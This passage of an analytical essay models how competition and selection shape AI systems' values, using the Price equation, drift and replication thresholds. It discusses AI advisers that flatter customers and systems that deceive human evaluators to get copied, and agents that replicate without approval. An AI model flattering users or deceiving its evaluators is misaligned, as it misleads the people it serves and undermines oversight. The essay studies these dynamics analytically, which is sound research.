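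Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but none of the limits they list is a number. An ordinary business agent that saves memories, revises its own prompt, browses the internet and stays in use only while it makes money already has four of the five properties. The fifth, replication, could have a numerical threshold. A lineage can spread if each copy makes, on average, more than one lasting copy of itself without anyone's approval, and it dies out if each makes fewer than one. Epidemiologists use the same threshold for diseases. A lineage just below the threshold would still be dangerous, because a small change could raise its average above one before it died out.

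### When buyers choose what pleases them

The domestication argument is most reassuring when the people who choose AI systems know what is good for them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees that AI has no evolved urge to dominate because people select it for usefulness, but adds that such selection favours sycophancy, or slavishly pleasing users. Chatbots have encouraged some people's paranoid or suicidal thinking by agreeing with them.

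Suppose customers ask an AI adviser about their business plans, and one plan in five is bad. Customers renew their subscriptions 90% of the time when told their plan is good and 50% of the time when told it is bad. An honest adviser keeps 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of its customers, while one that praises every plan keeps 90%. If each type's market share grows in proportion to its renewal rate, advisers that praise every plan will go from 10% of the market to more than half in 24 rounds.

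No agent in this example seeks power, and people make every decision about what to copy. Boudry would count this as domestication. He compares AI selected for engagement to cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive, and says the harm comes from human aims such as profit, not from blind evolution. This fairly assigns blame, but it makes domestication less reassuring. A customer who renews after a pleasant conversation has very little foresight, even if the seller has plenty. Darwin called a similar process unconscious selection, in which people favour certain animals and change the breed without meaning to.

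Airlines became safer partly because crashes are widely reported, but customers with bad plans may never connect their losses with the adviser. In the example, flattery stops paying only if more than four in nine of these customers discover the mistake before renewal and leave. In this case, the domestication argument is therefore still a reason to doubt that AI will want to rule people, but not a reason to expect that AI will serve them well.

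The problem could persist even with better designers. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that deliberately design their successors, so variation is no longer random. If deceiving human evaluators helps a system reproduce more than its real ability alone would, evolution selects for both ability and deception. Using objective criteria to decide which systems reproduce could reduce this risk. Such criteria are available for arithmetic and much of programming, but rarely for advice.

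Alignment may also have an advantage even where people do not fully control copying. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) describes alignment as a hedge against risks that hit many systems at once. Suppose good and bad years are equally common, and in bad years people repair only the AI systems that help them. Self-directed copies triple in a good year and shrink to a fifth in a bad one, while aligned copies grow by 10% every year. Over one good year and one bad year, a purely self-directed lineage shrinks to 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 times its original size, while an aligned one grows to 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times. A lineage that splits equally between the two types at the start of each year grows to 2.05 × 0.65 = 1.33 times its original size, so selection favours the mixture.

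This depends on people helping the right systems. If people choose them with less than a minimum accuracy, selection in that model favours no alignment at all, even if AI systems cannot restore themselves. Flattery makes it harder for people to tell which systems are the right ones.

### Ending the competition

If people cannot choose well while competing, they could try to stop competing. In a 2004 essay, *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that under some conditions only global coordination could keep evolution from eliminating what people care about. Suppose one group puts everything into growth and doubles each period, while another spends a tenth of its resources on art and leisure and grows 1.8 times. From an equal start, the second group falls to about 9% of the total after 22 periods. It cannot catch up by itself without giving up the art and leisure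 it wanted to protect. A 10% tax on the first group would make their growth equal, but someone has to be able to collect it from everyone who owes it.

Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a dominant AI system. Müller and colleagues want complete control over copying, which would require something close to a singleton for that one purpose, because a model published in one country can run in any other.

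One reply is that competition would continue inside the singleton. Departments would compete for budgets and officials for promotion, and if AI systems ran the government, someone would still decide which of them to copy. Those that looked loyal would be copied most, and their supervisors, like breeders, would have to judge them by behaviour alone. A defender of Bostrom's view can answer that internal rivals would compete under rules the singleton sets, with no need to match an outside enemy. But without an outside rival, a singleton could also keep bad rules for a very long time.

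Agreed limits are a weaker option. In the earlier trait race with rising costs, both sides stopped at 10 and lost 5 each. If they agreed to stop at 5, each would lose only 0.05 × 5² = 1.25. A side that secretly went to 10 would break even, which is 1.25 better than keeping the agreement. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, a fine of more than 2.5 would make cheating unprofitable on average. An agreement can work without a world government if the parties can inspect one another and enforce the fine.

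Boudry already agrees with Müller and colleagues on one such limit, their proposed ban on releasing self-replicating agents. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A slower pace would give testers more time to find rare failures. It wouldn't change what buyers reward, so the flattering advisers would still take over in 24 rounds, with more time between rounds.

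## What stability, cycling and escalation would each do to values

The flattering advisers spread because flattery kept customers. A population's values can also change because new agents differ from the ones they replace, whether or not the difference helps them. The Price equation, which Soubki and colleagues applied to training, separates these two sources of change. George Price, the biologist who devised it, also worked out evolutionarily stable strategies with Maynard Smith.

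### Selection and imperfect copying

One example of a value is the share of its income that an agent spends on ends that bring no competitive gain, such as art or helping strangers. The selection term in the Price equation is the covariance between this share and how fast an agent's resources grow relative to the average, so it is negative if the resources of agents that spend a larger share grow more slowly. The transmission term covers every way in which successors spend a larger or smaller share than their predecessors did.

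Suppose every agent earns 10% a period on what it owns. Half the resources belong to agents that reinvest everything and grow by 10%. The other half belong to agents that spend 1% of their income and grow by 9.9%. Average spending starts at 0.5% of income, and selection lowers it by about 0.00023 of a percentage point each period. Now suppose one in 2,000 of the agents that reinvest everything starts to spend 1%, perhaps because developers train new versions on human writing. Transmission then adds about 0.00025 of a point, so the value that leads agents to spend becomes more common even though it slows their growth.

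The two effects cancel out when the spenders hold 55% of the resources. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) treats the more familiar case, in which selection improves a trait and copying errors degrade it. Here selection weakens the value and copying errors restore it. If the errors also weakened the value, both terms would be negative and the value would die out.

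The Price equation is true by definition, so it can't predict anything without further assumptions. Critics have compared it to the footballer's remark that a team wins by scoring more goals than the other side. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) replies that a child who has never seen football needs to know this. He also notes that the selection term equals the variance in the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness against it. If every agent spent the same share, that variance would be zero, and selection couldn't reduce the spending, however wasteful, until someone released an agent that spent less.

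### What a tenth of a percentage point does

The model in *Alignment by Socialization* works out which behaviour makes a lineage grow fastest and measures the cost of departing from it. In the example above, that cost is 0.1 percentage points of growth. It looks trivial, but it compounds:

$$\left(\frac{1.10}{1.099}\right)^{1000} \approx 2.5, \qquad \left(\frac{1.10}{1.099}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 8{,}900.$$

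If copying is perfect, the spenders fall from half of all resources to 29% after 1,000 periods and about 0.01% after 10,000.

Bostrom separates two ways a group can lose a competition. It can run out of resources and die out, or it can survive with an ever smaller fraction of the total, without ever becoming poorer in absolute terms. He regards the second as a disaster too, because the winners consume resources that the losers would have put to better use.

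However, resources cannot grow by 10% a period for that long, because after 1,000 periods they would have multiplied by more than $10^{41}$. If they can grow only a trillion trillionfold, growth ends after about 580 periods, when the spenders are behind by a factor of 1.7. If owners can then defend what they hold, the spenders permanently keep 37% of the resources, but the gap keeps widening if rivals can still take resources from one another.

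Selection also needs the same values to stay advantageous for long enough. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, argues that technology has recently changed too fast for the practices that suit one stage of it to take over before the next stage arrives. A value that lowers growth by 0.1 points under one technology might raise it by 0.1 points under another. If the technology changes every 50 periods, a lineage with that value falls behind by less than 5% before the value starts to help. Assadi expects selection to have more time to work if technological change eventually slows down. Changing technology does not protect spending that is a handicap under every technology.

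### If spending can wait

The result changes if agents can postpone their spending without penalty. A third lineage that cares about art but reinvests everything for 1,000 periods would keep pace with the lineages that care only about growth. At the end, it would have 2.5 times as much to spend as the lineage that spent 1% of its income all along. This is called strategy-stealing, and if every agent did it, competition would no longer affect which values survive.

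But the lineage has to keep caring about art while it waits. Suppose that each period 0.1% of its resources pass to successors that don't. After 1,000 periods, only 37% still belongs to agents that want art. A lineage that spent 1% on art throughout, and kept valuing art by practising it, would have 40% as much as one that only grew. So even a 0.1% loss each period would make waiting slightly worse.

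Bostrom gives two more reasons to doubt that private saving would protect such values. Stronger rivals might steal the savings or get laws passed in their favour. If a million agents all want art to exist in the distant future, each may also leave the saving to the rest.

Waiting also favors patient agents. *Should we expect the future to be good* responds to a 2013 argument by Christiano that people who care about the long run will have disproportionate influence over it, and that the future will therefore be good if they share his values. The reply challenges every premise and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain. Patience doesn't guarantee good values, since an agent can wait centuries to achieve a selfish goal.

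### When strategies settle

At a stable mix of strategies, selection pushes the values tied to each strategy back towards a fixed share of the population. If the committed hawks in Hawk-Dove enjoy fighting, about 40% of the population will go on enjoying it. The share can still fluctuate. In the simulations by Willis and colleagues, the mix kept moving around a resting point, and no combination of model and instruction ever took over completely.

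Competition may settle into a stable outcome that people dislike. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. A lasting equilibrium could produce such a future. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, so they tended to win fights over territory, and eventually nearly everyone farmed. Yet early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than the people they displaced. Industry later transformed farming societies, but if technology stopped advancing, the next equilibrium might never be disrupted.

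A value that people want to keep is safe only while the conditions that favour it last. In the model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, people can make helpful AI systems common by restricting the others. After the restrictions end, helpfulness declines unless people keep rewarding it. Rewarding it takes effort because someone has to find out which systems really help, and if everybody shares the benefit equally, selection favours people who leave that work to others. The help that survives can also be too little to stop the human population from declining.

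Values that make no competitive difference drift at random. Suppose that half of the copycats value their word and half only fear retaliation. Each period, a new agent replaces every old one, and each new agent copies the motive of an old one picked at random. In a population of $N$ agents, the share $p$ that value their word typically moves in one period by

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

From an even split between two motives, each motive's share typically changes by about five percentage points per period with 100 agents, and by half a point with 10,000. These changes have no preferred direction, but copying can't bring back a motive that no agent still has. One of the two takes over, with no visible effect on prices, after about $1.4N$ periods on average, which is 140 periods for 100 agents and 14,000 for 10,000.

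For AI systems, $N$ is closer to the number of independent decisions about what to copy than to the number of agents running. If three companies each update a single model, a billion copies of those models may count as little more than three agents, and chance could eliminate a harmless value within a few releases.

Drift can also be mistaken for selection. If agents that value their word happen to leave more copies this period, the covariance in the Price equation is positive, even though the value didn't help them. Gardner avoids this by using expected fitness, averaged over everything that might have happened. The two motives have the same expected fitness, so the covariance is then zero. A value that doesn't affect fitness can also spread alongside a trait that does. Soubki and colleagues give the example of floppy ears, which spread among the foxes that Dmitry Belyaev bred only for tameness.

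Small biases in copying matter more here because selection doesn't oppose them. If one in 2,000 of the agents that value keeping their word switches to the other motive each period, and none switches back, 61% of the original group will still value it after 1,000 periods. Fewer than 1% will after 10,000.

Such a bias may not show up in tests of individual agents' stability. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) simulated conversations among personas based on profiles from the World Values Survey, an international poll. It compared the values each persona showed in its first two conversations with those it showed over its whole history. On the stricter of two measures, only 1.9% of personas changed when GPT-4o played them, and 6.4% when the small model Gemma-4-E4B did. Yet the spread of values across the population differed from the intended one. A test that uses an agent's first behaviour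 as its baseline will miss errors made in setting the agent up.

### When strategies cycle

In the rock-paper-scissors example, the shares of the types loop endlessly if the population is infinitely large. In a finite population, chance pushes the shares off their loop, on average towards wider loops, until one type disappears when its share is low.

In *How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift?*, Schenk, Schulenburg and Traulsen (2020) measured how long types can cycle before chance eliminates one. They simulated two types of host and two types of parasite, with each parasite suited to one host, and ran every setting 1,000 times. One type always died out eventually unless mutation or reintroduction brought types back. Types disappeared sooner in models that let the total population grow and shrink, since a rare type may not survive when the total population is small. In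 larger populations, types lasted longer if each individual competed with its whole population, because that kind of competition makes the cycles smaller.

A value that cycles can disappear by chance at a low point, when few agents hold it. Suppose that five agents hold the value at the bottom of each cycle, and that each leaves a random number of copies, averaging one. The chance that none of them leaves any is $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%. Over 100 such cycles, the chance of losing the value is about 49%. The risk is much higher if the five agents share a model and a data centre, because a single failure could remove them all.

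When Schenk and colleagues started with 20 host types and 20 parasite types, the number of types fell exponentially. Reintroducing an extinct parasite that happened to suit the current hosts could wipe out every other parasite type. Regular mutation that recreated lost types let the cycles resume, with occasional takeovers between them.

AI companies can bring back a lost strategy from a stored file, but they have less reason to bring back the values that went with it. A developer who needs an agent that plays rock can train a new one, and it will beat scissors just as well without the old agent's values.

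### When strategies escalate

Each side spent 5 in the trait race, or 10 once the cost of each unit had halved, and would spend 20 if it halved again. If each side's income stayed at 20, the amount left for whatever it values would fall from 15 to 10 and then to nothing. If income instead doubled each time the cost halved, the race would always take a quarter of it, and the amount left would rise from 15 to 30 and then 60.

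Agents that put all their resources into a race may still care about other things. Bostrom mentions the possibility that agents that value art or play survive only by permanently suppressing those inclinations. They might cut back on art and play as soon as they foresee that rivals will overtake them. Until the race stopped, an outsider could not tell whether an agent had lost a value or was only suppressing it.

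A truce would let agents act on values that competition had suppressed, but it could not restore values that selection had already removed. This loss is Assadi's second route to a future that nobody chose. Competition changes what the competitors want, so even if they later gain full control over the future, they use it to pursue the changed values.

Spending that looks wasteful sometimes helps an agent compete. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is fit enough to carry it, and a company that builds a concert hall shows lenders that it can afford one. In such cases, agents that spend more tend to grow faster. Bostrom doubts that this would protect much of what people care about, because future agents could prove their wealth more cheaply through an auditor, and many costly displays have no worth in themselves. For example, Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying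 their own property.

Bostrom is more hopeful about alliances. If a race became a general war over resources, coalitions might recruit both agents that care about art and agents that care only about growth. If agents could bind themselves to a coalition permanently, those that care about art on the winning side would be safe afterwards, though the war could destroy much.

### When new systems keep replacing old ones

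When new AI systems replace the ones that hold a value, the value disappears unless the newcomers share it. Suppose ten AI systems divide a market and each newcomer displaces one at random. The chance that a particular original system remains after 50 arrivals is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%.

Whether a value survives then depends largely on who builds the newcomers. If a single developer builds them all and passes the value on 99% of the time, the value has a 61% chance of lasting through 50 versions without a break. If rivals with no interest in the value build the newcomers, the market's original values almost entirely disappear.

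Assadi suggests that owners could reset a system whose goals had drifted. But a reset also erases the tactics the system has learned since, which is a drawback in a fast-moving market. The owner would need a way to restore the old values while keeping the new tactics.

### Strong and weak links to success

Two trading firms might have owners with different values, one who gives the profits to hospitals and one who buys racing yachts. If both firms buy faster computers until neither gains by going further, their strategies change a great deal but their values stay the same, although hospitals and yachts both get less money. Among the copycats, by contrast, one motive could entirely replace the other without changing how any agent played.

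Now suppose that the first owner thinks it wrong to spend money on speed while patients go untreated, and so stays out of the race, losing 10 instead of 5 in the earlier figures. If investors move their money to the more successful firm, the owner's value loses influence because it now affects how the firm competes. The more a value changes how fast an agent spreads, the more strongly it is linked to success.

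| What strategies do | Values with a strong link to success | Values with a weak link to success |
|---|---|---|
| Settle | Selection holds them near a fixed level, welcome or not | They wander by chance, and small copying biases add up |
| Cycle | They rise and fall with their strategy and may vanish at a low point | The cycle gives them no push, but they still drift |
| Escalate | Those that hold an agent back lose influence, and those that drive it on gain | They can last, but agents have less to spend on them unless income keeps up |
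| Turn over endlessly | They last only while they help newcomers get in | They leave with their holders unless developers pass them on |
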